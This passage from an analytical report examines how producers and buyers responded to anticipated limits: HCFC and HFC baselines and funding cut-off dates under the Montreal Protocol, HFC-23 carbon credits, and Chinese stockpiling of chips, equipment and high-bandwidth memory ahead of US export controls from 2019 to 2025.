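The available figures show fast growth but no clear acceleration. EIA's chart puts China's HCFC production at no more than 18,000 ODP tonnes in 2005. The chemical regulation service ChemRadar gives the 2009–10 baseline as 29,100 ODP tonnes, and the increase implies growth of at least 11% a year. According to the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau, a Chinese vice-minister said in 2011 that HCFCs had grown by 11% a year over three years.

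Before the parties chose the new base years, EIA had used World Bank data to project growth of 10.9% a year in developing countries' consumption. Actual growth in China was therefore about what EIA had expected without a baseline race. Producers may still have raced to increase their baselines, because the 2008–09 recession should have slowed demand, and some deliberate extra production could have made up for it.

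### A cut-off date that moved by twelve years

If the fund had applied its 1995 cut-off date to HCFCs, many newer factories would have had no money to convert. In the 2007 decision, the parties told the fund's Executive Committee to change its criteria for these factories.

The committee took more than two years to agree on a new date. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2009) lists the date among the unresolved issues, along with whether to pay for "second conversions" by firms that had already taken money to switch from CFCs to HCFCs. In April 2010 the committee decided not to fund the conversion of any HCFC-based manufacturing capacity installed after 21 September 2007. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) gives the full criteria.

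The committee had backdated the rule to the last day of the Montreal meeting. As in 1995, nobody could rush to finish a factory in time, but firms that built between 2007 and 2010 did not know at the time whether they would qualify.

The new date also gave future investors reason to think that a cut-off date might move again if enough countries had built after it. A company that built an HCFC factory in 2000 could not get a grant under the 1995 rule, but could become eligible ten years later.

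The 2007 date applied to factories that used HCFCs, such as those making foam and air conditioners. In July 2010, the committee still had no guidelines for plants that made the chemicals. It still had none five years later, according to Seidel, Ye and Andersen in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*. They report that the committee kept disagreeing about plants that had already received money to convert from CFCs to HCFCs.

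India's CFC agreement had already ruled out a second payment for plants that switched to HCFCs, even if the parties later changed the treaty.

### Paying China to close HCFC plants, including idle ones

The committee reached a deal with China in April 2013 without general guidelines. China, which made 92% of developing countries' HCFCs, would end HCFC production for controlled uses by 2030 and receive up to $385 million. Seidel and colleagues say the fund would pay this over 17 years. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives the total as $380 million.

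The first $95 million covered four years, in which China had to meet the freeze and the 10% cut. The fund would verify China's progress before releasing more, and would deduct from later payments any interest China earned on the money. China also had to dismantle the closed production lines. Plants that took the money could not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit.

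The price was low compared with the CFC deal. UNEP's figures for the total reduction, 4.3 million tonnes or 300,000 ODP tonnes, imply that an average tonne of Chinese HCFCs counted as 0.07 ODP tonnes. China's baseline of 29,100 ODP tonnes was therefore about 417,000 physical tonnes:

| | CFC deal, 1999 | HCFC deal, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $150 million | up to $385 million |
| Payment period | 10 years | 17 years |
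| Payment per physical tonne of yearly output | about $3,000 | about $920 |
| Payment per tonne for each year of the deal | about $300 | about $54 |

In its 2007 market research, EIA found HCFCs for as little as $1 a kilogram, or $1,000 a tonne. Even at that price, compensation of $54 a year was about 5% of the sales value, compared with about 27% for CFCs. An investor who had built an HCFC plant mainly to collect compensation would probably have lost money.

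The Chinese government's estimate of the benefit looks high. Compared with constant production at the baseline level, the treaty's cuts would avoid about 192,000 ODP tonnes from 2015 to the end of 2030. Reaching 300,000 requires assuming that production would otherwise have kept growing, or that China would cut faster than the schedule required.

China also agreed to retire production capacity that it was not using. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* describes the money as partly for this. ACHR News, an air-conditioning trade publication, describes it as something China agreed to do in addition to closing working plants. Neither ACHR News nor UNEP gives a separate dollar figure for the unused capacity.

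There is a good case against paying for idle capacity. An idle production line earns no profit, so its owner loses little when it closes, and paying for unused lines rewards companies for building too many. Seidel and colleagues report that, when the fund decided how much to pay for CFC closures, it took into account how much of a plant's capacity the owner had used.

But companies can restart idle production lines. If the fund had closed only working plants, their competitors could have used spare equipment to supply the same customers. A national production limit should prevent this if the government enforces it, but dismantling the equipment gives some protection when enforcement fails. The illegal CFC-11 production already under way in China in 2013 shows why that protection was useful.

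Countries that bought China's HCFCs also stood to benefit from the deal. The World Bank (2013) said other developing countries used nearly half of China's HCFC output, and that a smaller supply would help more than 130 national programmes reduce consumption. As with India's CFC exports, donors were paying to close factories whose cheap products made the donors' other projects harder.

The remaining producers were in Mexico, India, Argentina, North Korea and Venezuela. At the parties' meeting later in 2013, UNEP recorded concern that the fund had still not financed the closure of the last HCFC plants. In May 2026, the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel was still estimating the cost of phasing out HCFC production (TEAP 2026).

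### Carbon credits for destroying a by-product

Some HCFC-22 plants had another reason to keep production high. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, let companies in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions under its Clean Development Mechanism. They could sell these credits to buyers in industrialised countries. Making HCFC-22 also produces a small amount of HFC-23, which warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A plant that destroyed its HFC-23 could earn credits for it:

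credit income per tonne of HCFC-22 = tonnes of HFC-23 produced with it × 11,700 × price of a credit

If a plant produced 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23 with each tonne of HCFC-22, and credits sold for $10 each, destroying the HFC-23 earned $3,510 in credits per tonne of HCFC-22. That was more than three times the lowest HCFC price EIA had found. TEAP (2007) calculated that the credits could be worth up to ten times the cost of destroying the gas, and that at expected carbon prices they would bring in more than sales of the HCFC-22 itself.

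A company could try to earn more by making more HCFC-22, or by running its plant to produce more HFC-23 with each tonne. TEAP considered by-product rates from 1.5% to 4%. At $10 a credit, a plant earned $1,755 per tonne of HCFC-22 at the lowest rate and $4,680 at the highest.

The rules limited the first method by tying credits to past production. According to EIA, a plant qualified only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. According to TEAP, increases in production at these plants would not earn further credits. About 260,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year qualified, roughly two-thirds of developing countries' output. The plants were running at about 70% of capacity, so they could have made another 110,000 tonnes, but the credits gave them no direct incentive to.

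The credits could still increase production indirectly. A company with a large income from its eligible tonnes could sell HCFC-22 cheaply to win customers. TEAP thought prices were unlikely to fall across the refrigeration market, but that some producers might undercut competitors locally. It also thought low prices might lead foam makers that had stopped using HCFC-22 to return to it. People EIA interviewed, from Latin America to South-East Asia, complained of falling prices and a flood of HCFC products. EIA suspected the credits were the cause, although China's spare capacity could have had the same effect.

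Negotiators were also considering credits for new plants. That gave companies a reason to build before the rules changed, much as the prospect of compensation had done for CFC producers.

Inside Climate News (2021) later reported that producers, mostly in China, had made excess HCFC-22 and run their plants as inefficiently as possible to earn more credits. The claim about inefficiency fits the rules better than the claim about excess output, because a plant at its limit earned no credits for additional HCFC-22. Comparing each plant's output and by-product rate in periods with and without credits would test either claim.

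Any extra HCFC-22 mattered because EIA estimated that HCFC-22 emissions had about five times the warming effect of the HFC-23 by-product. If the credits had made producers sell about a fifth more HCFC-22 for uses that release it, the extra warming would have cancelled the benefit of destroying the HFC-23.

TEAP wanted to keep the credits because it saw no other reliable way to stop HFC-23 emissions in the short term. It proposed that governments tax away the income from the credits, and that new plants join the scheme on the same terms. This would have kept the environmental benefit without the incentive to make more HCFC-22.

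The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013, and their price collapsed. Inside Climate News reports that global HFC-23 emissions soon exceeded their level before the scheme began. EIA puts total HFC-23 emissions since 2016 at almost 106,000 tonnes, equivalent to 1.56 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Ending the credits removed a reason to overproduce, but it also removed many plants' reason to destroy the gas.

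### The HFC baseline

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next group of substitutes, do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed to limit them in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, and the limits are set in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. China's baseline is its average HFC level in 2020–22 plus 65% of its HCFC baseline. Its freeze began in 2024, and it has to cut 10% by 2029, 30% by 2035, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2045.

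The parties had more than three years between choosing the base years and the start of 2020, compared with fifteen months for HCFCs. The reward for extra production was also large:

| | CFCs | HCFCs | HFCs in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base years | 1995–97 | 2009–10 | 2020–22 |
| Year the parties chose them | 1987 | 2007 | 2016 |
| Start of freeze | July 1999 | 2013 | 2024 |
| Later allowance per extra tonne in the base years | 2.3 tonnes | 5.8 tonnes | 5.5 tonnes by the end of 2044 |
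| The same, discounted at 10% a year | 1.3 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes | 2.2 tonnes |
| Cut-off date for funding conversions | July 1995 | 21 September 2007 | 1 January 2020 |

The HFC allowance also never falls to zero, so each extra tonne still adds 0.2 tonnes a year to it from 2045 onwards. A company that lost $100 on an extra tonne in 2020–22 would have made an overall profit if the government gave the company the full allowance and each later tonne of allowance was worth more than about $46.

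This time the parties set the cut-off date when they adopted the amendment. Capacity installed after 1 January 2020 does not qualify for funding in countries with base years of 2020–22, and the date is 1 January 2024 for countries with base years of 2024–26. Investors therefore knew the date before they built, unlike with CFCs and HCFCs, but they also had more than three years to install equipment that would still qualify.

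In both groups, the cut-off date falls at the start of the base period. A factory built in 2021 therefore could not get a grant, but it could help to raise China's baseline, so there was still a reason to build.

ChemRadar gives China's HFC baselines as 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for production and 905 million for use. Based on UNEP's climate figures for the HCFC deal, about 500 million tonnes of the production baseline came from HCFCs. China's HFC production therefore averaged roughly 1.35 billion tonnes in 2020–22, and the freeze allowed about a third more than that. After the 10% cut, the limit will still be about 1.67 billion tonnes. By this rough calculation, it will not fall below the 2020–22 average until 2035 at the earliest.

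The HCFC part of the formula gives countries room to replace HCFCs with HFCs. Nobody could inflate that part in 2020–22, because the HCFC base years were long past. But every extra tonne of HFCs in those years raised the baseline as much as it would have without the HCFC part. A generous limit reduces the incentive to inflate the baseline only if it makes the allowance less valuable.

Companies may also compete for a share of the national limit. In China, the environment ministry caps total production capacity and allocates quotas to the companies that apply (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). If companies expect the ministry to base quotas on past output, each has a reason to sell more in the base years, even at a loss. A larger share for one company comes partly from its competitors' shares, so companies can overproduce even when the country as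 a whole has plenty of allowance.

Low prices in 2020–22 and higher ones after 2024 would be consistent with a race for quotas but would not prove it, because ordinary overcapacity also lowers prices and any quota that restricts supply raises them. Company accounts in which producers justify losses by citing future quotas would be better evidence of the motive.

China did restrict new plants before its freeze. Yang writes that China typically bans new capacity for a controlled chemical a couple of years ahead, and cites an environment ministry notice on the first group of HFC production projects. Officials explained the notice in January 2022, two years before the freeze and at the start of the last base year. By then companies had had two base years to add capacity, and they could still raise output at their existing plants in the third.

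The fund has become more generous about repeat conversions. According to UNEP, its HFC rules make firms eligible if they had already switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs, including firms that paid for that switch themselves. This is fairer to companies that acted early and makes it easier for governments to accept new limits. But it also gives companies less reason to avoid a substitute that the treaty is likely to restrict next.

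### What the limits reduced and what they moved

The faster HCFC schedule reduced the use of HCFCs. Estimates made in 2007 of developing countries' HCFC demand in 2015 ranged from 489,000 to 786,000 tonnes. Their consumption in about 2016 was 359,969 tonnes, according to Refindustry's *HCFC consumption and production in developing countries*, and their HCFC-22 production had been falling since 2014. Yang reports that China had halved its HCFCs by 2023.

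The figures are still somewhat uncertain. Refindustry puts developing countries' HCFC-22 production in 2016 at 16,191 ODP tonnes and their consumption at 14,288, a difference of about 35,000 physical tonnes. EIA (2025) notes that these countries' HCFC production has exceeded their consumption every year since 2014. Exports to industrialised countries and unreported use could each explain part of the difference.

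Some of the new production capacity was for HFCs. China spent $17 million of its CFC closure money on a plant that could make 5,000 tonnes a year of the refrigerant HFC-134a. By October 2015, a year before the Kigali Amendment, nine Chinese producers were making another HFC, HFC-32. Seidel and colleagues attribute China's growth in these chemicals to cheap raw materials, low energy prices and expertise, and note that HFC-134a production in developing countries began to grow rapidly around 2005, after the first process patents had expired. These companies had good commercial reasons to build, but each limit also created demand for a substitute that the treaty did not yet restrict.

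The limits also still excluded production for use as raw material. In 2007 TEAP expected demand for HCFCs as raw material to keep growing beyond 2050. The clause in China's 2013 deal stopped funded plants from moving into raw-material production, but other companies could still build new plants for it. According to ChemRadar, China's national plan for 2025–30 calls for stricter environmental assessments of such projects and bans direct emissions of by-products without a quota.

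The rules that most limited early building left companies little to gain from it. Past output determined which HCFC-22 plants could earn carbon credits, and the 2007 decision sharply reduced the value of a larger HCFC baseline. Funding cut-off dates limited it less, because a company could ignore them if it expected sales or quotas to pay for its plant. The HFC schedule again based allowances on production in future years, which it announced well in advance. For countries on the later HFC schedule, extra production will keep raising the baseline until 31 December 2026.

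## 2019 to 2024: buying AI chips and memory before US export controls

Under the HFC schedule, producers knew more than three years ahead which years would set their limits. Chinese chip buyers had no such schedule. After the US government announced a control, they had at most four months to take delivery, and often no time at all. Many therefore started buying before a control was announced, when they could only guess what it would cover.

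### Huawei's last orders from TSMC

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs many of its own chips. In 2020 it depended on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, to produce the most advanced ones. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. TSMC could keep selling to Huawei until a year later, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with US technology.

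By early 2020 the chip industry knew that such a rule was possible. According to KrASIA, Reuters reported in late March that senior US officials had agreed on measures against TSMC's sales to Huawei. The rule took effect about seven weeks later, on 15 May, and the Federal Register (2020) published it on 19 May. Until 14 September, TSMC could still ship chips without a licence if it had started making them before 15 May.

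Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won't Last Long* (2020) described this as a 120-day grace period for orders placed before 15 May. The rule was stricter, because an order counted only if production had begun. Like the Multilateral Fund's backdated cut-off dates, the rule left companies no time to qualify.

Huawei seems to have tried to place a large last order, but accounts conflict. The Financial Express' *Huawei to stockpile more chips as US tightens technology restrictions* cites an industry analyst who said Huawei had placed a $700 million order for TSMC's most advanced chips just before the rule. Chinascope's *Huawei Placed Emergency Order with TSMC* dates the order to 18 May, three days after the rule took effect, and mentions Japanese sources who said TSMC had refused it.

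On 18 May, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei. TSMC dismissed the report as a market rumour, according to TechCentral's *TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions* (2020). Two months later, TSMC confirmed that it had stopped taking new Huawei orders on 15 May, according to Frumusanu's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (2020). An order from 18 May therefore can't have gone ahead, but one from the week before could have, though only for chips that TSMC began making within days.

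Even chips that qualified may not all have arrived in time. PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* says TSMC delivered 8.8 million of the 15 million chips Huawei ordered from its newest production line. PhoneArena is a phone news site and not a strong source for factory output. But TSMC had just started mass production on that line, so a shortfall is believable.

### The reserve Huawei had already built

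Huawei bought far more chips before the US rule's September 2020 cut-off than it could have bought in the final weeks alone. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that TSMC began raising output of the Tiangang, a Huawei chip for 5G base stations, in late 2019, months before the US announced the rule. TSMC had shipped more than two million by the cut-off, according to the report, which TechCentral carried in October 2020.

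Huawei had started stockpiling other parts even earlier, at the end of 2018, soon after Canada arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, according to Nikkei's sources, cited in CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). By May 2019 it had enough key parts for 6 to 12 months and enough of the less important ones for about three, according to Notebookcheck's summary of another Nikkei report. Huawei had also had an earlier warning, according to Caixin, when the US imposed similar sanctions on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, in 2018.

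Most of these details come from unnamed sources, but Huawei has confirmed that it built up stocks. The day after the US put the company on the Entity List, the head of its chip unit told staff that its reserves would last at least a year, Yicai Global reported. In March 2021 Ken Hu, then Huawei's chairman, said the company had spent a lot of cash building up stocks because of the sanctions (Cha, in *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage... Chinese Huawei "Stockpiled Enough for 2 Years"*).

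The company's accounts show how large the reserve was. The table combines Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* with growth rates for earlier years from Caixin and from Barrett (2021), in *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off*:

| End of year | Inventories | As a share of that year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 97 billion yuan | 13% |
| 2019 | 167.4 billion yuan | 19% |
| 2020 | 167.7 billion yuan | 19% |
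| 2021 | 161.3 billion yuan | 25% |

The 2019 figure is the value of everything Huawei had in stock at the end of that year, although CnTechPost describes it as the amount Huawei spent on stockpiling during the year. If inventories had grown only as fast as revenue in 2019, they would have reached about 115 billion yuan. The other 52 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, is a rough estimate of the extra reserve. The disputed emergency order of May 2020 was worth about a tenth of that.

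Huawei's total inventories rose by less than 1% in 2020, even though this was the year of the last orders. It may have been replacing chips it used in the phones and base stations it sold. Barrett blames the rush to buy chips for a 61.5% fall in Huawei's cash flow that year, but with inventories almost unchanged, this can be the main reason only if Huawei also paid its suppliers faster or in advance. In 2021, revenue fell by 29% and inventories by only 4%, so the rise in inventories as a share of revenue does not mean that Huawei bought more.

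Huawei is large enough for its purchases to affect national trade figures. One analyst estimated that it normally accounts for 8–9% of world semiconductor demand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei’s Chip Stockpiling Bring China’s 2018 Trade Surplus Down?* asks whether the company's stockpiling helps explain why China's imports of manufactured goods were so strong in 2018. But if Huawei started stockpiling only at the end of the year, as Nikkei's sources said, the stockpiling can't explain much of that year's imports.

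The choice of chips fits the buying rule for goods that become outdated. Sheng Linghai, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Caixin that stockpiling chips made more sense for base stations than for phones, because telecoms companies keep base stations for longer, while a phone maker loses customers if it uses last year's processor.

Huawei also had to guess which chips the US would restrict next. The May 2020 rule covered chips made to Huawei's own designs, and in June analysts still expected the company to buy standard phone chips from other suppliers, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. Later that year the bureau extended the control again, in a rule summarised in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security 2020*. Bloomberg's sources said that losing access to ready-made chips finally crippled the phone business.

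### SMIC's machines and spare parts

In 2020 SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, was buying more chipmaking equipment from American, European and Japanese suppliers than it needed for the year, several industry sources told Nikkei Asia (*China's SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions*, KrASIA). Its orders included machines for lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), etching, cleaning and testing, and more than a year's supply of parts that wear out. SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers had also set up a central warehouse for a shared reserve of parts.

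One of the sources said SMIC became alarmed at the start of 2020, when the industry learned that the US might stop foreign suppliers from using American technology for Huawei, SMIC's largest customer. In a letter dated 25 September 2020, the US Commerce Department told American companies that they needed a licence to keep supplying SMIC. SMIC had therefore had almost nine months to prepare, but the government gave no notice before imposing the control. A source at an American toolmaker said that SMIC had ordered more machines than its expansion plans required. SMIC was still waiting for some of them, and the supplier no longer knew whether it could ship them.

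SMIC had a lot to lose from US export controls because US companies held more than 80% of the market for several essential kinds of equipment, according to Bernstein Research. One of the firm's analysts estimated that Chinese toolmakers could meet at most 10% of China's needs. In late 2019, US pressure had already delayed SMIC's order from the Dutch company ASML for a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light, the most advanced form of lithography.

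SMIC raised its planned investment for 2020 from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, more than twice its 2019 revenue. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, denied that the company was buying more because of possible US controls. The investment plan alone is not enough to tell whether he was right, because SMIC also had government backing and was trying to catch up with TSMC.

The spare parts are better evidence of stockpiling than the machines. A chipmaker that is only expanding needs more machines and enough parts to run them. A year's supply of parts doesn't increase output, but it keeps existing machines running if deliveries stop. Customs records and toolmakers' sales by country can show how much equipment China bought before later controls, but both include machines for new factories as well as precautionary purchases. Comparing purchases of parts with the number of machines in use would help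 distinguish expansion from stockpiling.

### The A100 and H100: a control without notice

The first US controls on AI accelerators left buyers no time to respond. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia in writing that it needed a licence to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, "effective immediately", according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The general rule followed six weeks later, on 7 October, so the government had stopped the main seller before a published rule could set off a rush to buy.

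The new requirement might block about $400 million in sales that Nvidia had expected to make to China that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The government let Nvidia continue some other work involving the chips until March or September 2023, but did not let it sell them to Chinese customers. Nvidia could offer those customers the much slower A30 and, from November 2022, the A800, a version of the A100 with connections slow enough to fall outside the rule.

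There is little sign that Chinese firms rushed to stock up on the A800 before the US could restrict it. StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2023 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of Nvidia's November 2022 earnings call, reports that substitute products had largely made up for the lost sales, but that Chinese demand was weak and would probably stay weak the next quarter. Nvidia had also taken a $702 million inventory charge because of weak demand in China. The risk of future controls was not enough to cause a surge in orders while customers had little use for more chips.

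### The A800 orders of 2023

Demand changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, as Chinese internet companies began building their own language models. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of the report, about $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to be delivered in 2023, and $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already had 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and had ordered nearly 70,000 A800s for 2024, worth about $700 million.

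The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, gave two reasons for the orders. According to JW Insights, the companies feared new export controls and needed chips for their own models. In *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023), Nvidia gave an explanation that did not involve controls: internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. Nvidia had an interest in making the orders sound routine, since reports of a rush could have encouraged the US to act sooner. But its description of the market was accurate. In a filing for the quarter to April 2023, Nvidia said it had at times needed more than 12 months to fill orders and had secured much more data-centre supply for the second half of its financial year.

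The delivery dates fit both explanations. Four-fifths of the orders by value were for delivery in 2024, which looks like ordinary planning, because a company that expected a ban within months would want its chips in 2023. But if Nvidia had no more chips to sell for 2023, a worried buyer could only order for 2024 and hope the chips arrived before the ban.

On 17 October 2023, the bureau released a rule that covered the A800 and H800. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, and Nvidia told investors that it would start thirty days after publication, so Chinese customers seemed to have a month to collect whatever Nvidia could ship. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on its data-centre chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This cut the notice from 31 days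 to six. The bureau declined to comment on why, but an obvious possible reason is that it wanted to stop a last-minute rush.

After that date Nvidia needed a licence to deliver the A800s that ByteDance had ordered for 2024 and any other restricted chips in the $4 billion. The reported $5 billion is therefore a poor measure of what Chinese companies obtained. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reported that data-centre sales to China "declined significantly" in the quarter after the rule. China's share of data-centre revenue dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage, from 19% in the financial year that ended in January 2023, according to Quartz.

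Nvidia said the earlier start date would not meaningfully affect its near-term results, because demand was so strong elsewhere. That demand also explains why Chinese companies could not simply buy a larger reserve. Every chip they wanted had another buyer, and Nvidia had little reason to put them first.

### High-bandwidth memory

Buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were more successful. In August 2024, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) cited three sources who said that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling HBM from Samsung. The companies had been buying more since early that year. One source said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Tencent and satellite manufacturers were also buying, and the chip design start-up Haawking had recently placed an order.

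About a week earlier, Reuters had reported that the US planned to publish new controls in August and that they would probably cover HBM. Buyers expected to have only a few weeks, but the rule did not appear until December and gave exporters until the end of that month. Buyers therefore had about five months from the report, and the delay helped them because they already knew which product to buy.

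Market conditions also helped Chinese firms buy memory. Of the three large HBM makers, the US company Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and South Korea's SK Hynix had sold all its output for 2024 and almost all of it for 2025. That left Samsung, whose Chinese customers mostly wanted HBM2E, a type two generations behind the newest. The shortage was in the most advanced memory, so Chinese firms were mostly not competing with Nvidia for the same product. In 2023, by contrast, they had competed with American internet companies for the same GPUs. One source said Huawei was already using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend AI accelerators, so it knew the older memory would work.

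Memory also loses value more slowly than processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of the memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as computing performance. At that rate, memory from one of today's best GPUs would still have more than half the bandwidth of the best available in three years. (These figures are for all the memory on a GPU, so they also depend on how many stacks the maker installs.) HBM2E was already old when the companies bought it, but that mattered less because Huawei and the Chinese memory maker CXMT were still developing HBM2, the generation before it.

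The 30% share is an imperfect measure of stockpiling. It comes from one unnamed person, and ordinary Chinese purchases could make up a large share if Samsung was selling little HBM elsewhere. Some of those purchases may also have replaced memory that Micron no longer sold in China. Yang and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate how much HBM the companies had stored. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in December 2024, which is a clearer sign of a rush.

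### Notice periods and purchases

The table shows how much warning buyers had of each control and what they are known or thought to have bought. "On the record" means in company accounts, filings or public statements.

| Control | First public warning | Announced | Took effect | On the record | Unnamed sources and outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei on the Entity List | 2018, from the sanctions on ZTE | 16 May 2019 | At once, with temporary exceptions | Huawei said its chips would last at least a year | 6–12 months of key parts |
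| Foreign-made chips for Huawei | By early 2020 | 15 May 2020 | At once for new production, 14 September for chips already in production | Inventories up 73% in 2019, almost unchanged in 2020 | More than two million base-station chips, and a disputed $700 million order |
| Equipment for SMIC | Early 2020 | 25 September 2020 | At once | Planned investment for 2020 raised from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion | More machines than planned lines needed, and over a year's supply of parts |
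| A100 and H100 | – | 26 August 2022 to Nvidia, 7 October to others | At once for Nvidia | About $400 million of expected sales at risk | – |
| A800 and H800 | By August 2023 | 17 October 2023 | 23 October for Nvidia, 17 November for others | Data-centre sales to China fell significantly afterwards | $5 billion of orders, mostly for 2024 |
| HBM | About the end of July 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | – | 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, and seven million stacks in December |

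In four of the six cases, buyers could do little after the announcement because the control applied to new business immediately or, for the A800, within days. The exceptions are the chips that TSMC was already making for Huawei and the HBM that Samsung could ship in December 2024, and buyers could place new orders only for the HBM.

Huawei and SMIC both started stockpiling months before any rule was published, because they had seen the US act against a similar company or a major customer. Eliminating official notice periods would not have prevented those purchases. The US had more control over the timing in 2024, when the press reported officials' plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) four months before the rule was published.

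### How much was ordinary demand

Chinese companies would have bought many of these goods even if they had expected no controls. Huawei's reserve is the clearest case of buying beyond ordinary needs. Its inventories grew by about 71 billion yuan in 2019, and revenue growth explains only about a quarter of that increase. Some of the rest may have been normal preparation for building China's 5G networks. Chinese carriers built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei won more than half of the state-owned carriers' 5G orders in the first part of 2020. Even TSMC, which made Huawei's base-station chips, found it hard to tell stockpiling from real demand. Huawei's orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated global demand, according to one of Bloomberg's sources.

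Ordinary demand explains much more of the buying in 2023. Chinese companies had the same reason to fear a tighter rule in November 2022 as in August 2023, but their orders surged only after they started building language models. Customers elsewhere, who faced no export controls, were also buying far more. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 217% in the financial year that ended in January 2024, so Chinese companies could have tripled their spending over that period without outpacing customers elsewhere.

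China's share of Nvidia's sales gives a rough upper limit on the extra purchases. The share was 19% in the financial year that ended in January 2023, and Fortune (2024) reports that it had at times been as high as a quarter. If it rose from 19% to 25% in 2023, before the October rule, Chinese customers would have spent $25 for every $75 that other customers spent. Spending $17.60 would have kept their share at 19%, so the other $7.40, about 30% of their spending, would have been extra. The true figure may be much lower, because China's share could have reached a quarter before 2023, when nobody was stockpiling AI chips on a large scale.

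This calculation covers only the chips that Nvidia delivered, and Chinese companies may have wanted a much larger reserve than they could get. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2024 that the company was trying to "allocate fairly" among its customers. The chip shortage would have limited Chinese purchases regardless of how much buyers feared export controls. The fall in sales after October 2023 does not show how much they had stored either, because the export control stopped the sales.

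For HBM, the amount in storage is roughly what Chinese companies imported minus what they used:

stacks in storage = stacks imported − (accelerators made × stacks in each)

The December 2024 shipments were too large for immediate use. Even at eight stacks per accelerator, seven million stacks would be enough for 875,000 accelerators, almost nine times the number of A800s that four of China's largest internet companies had ordered for delivery in 2023. Most of the December stacks must therefore have gone into storage, although Chinese chipmakers could expect to use them over the following years. It is harder to tell how much of the memory bought in the first half of 2024 was stored, because Huawei was making Ascend accelerators at the time and needed memory for them.

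## 2025 and 2026: large orders, and Beijing's limits on imports

In early 2025, Chinese companies were placing large orders for another Nvidia chip, the H20, when the US government stopped the sales. A year later, the US was licensing exports of a much faster chip, the H200, but the Chinese government was blocking most imports of it.

### The H20 orders and the April 2025 licence requirement

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800. The chip computes slowly enough to stay below the control threshold, but its memory is fast, so it is useful for running trained models. By February 2025 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s. The Reuters journalist Nellis attributes the increase to rapidly growing demand for low-cost models from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up.

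On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to a Nvidia filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. The H20's fast memory, which had made it worth buying, was now a reason to restrict it. The government said it was worried that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. As in 2022, it told Nvidia before it told the public, so customers had no chance to place a last order.

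Chinese companies had already bought a lot of chips. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, although it needed an export licence for the last two and a half weeks. Those sales were close to the $5 billion of chips that four Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered in 2023 for delivery over two years.

The H20 brought in about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter. China's share had been around 5% in early 2024. If that was its share in the year-earlier quarter, sales to China roughly quadrupled over the year, while sales to everyone else rose by about 60%. Fear of a new control may explain some of this difference. But Chinese purchases in early 2024 were unusually low because the A800 had just become unavailable, and DeepSeek's success gave Chinese companies a reason to buy unrelated to controls.

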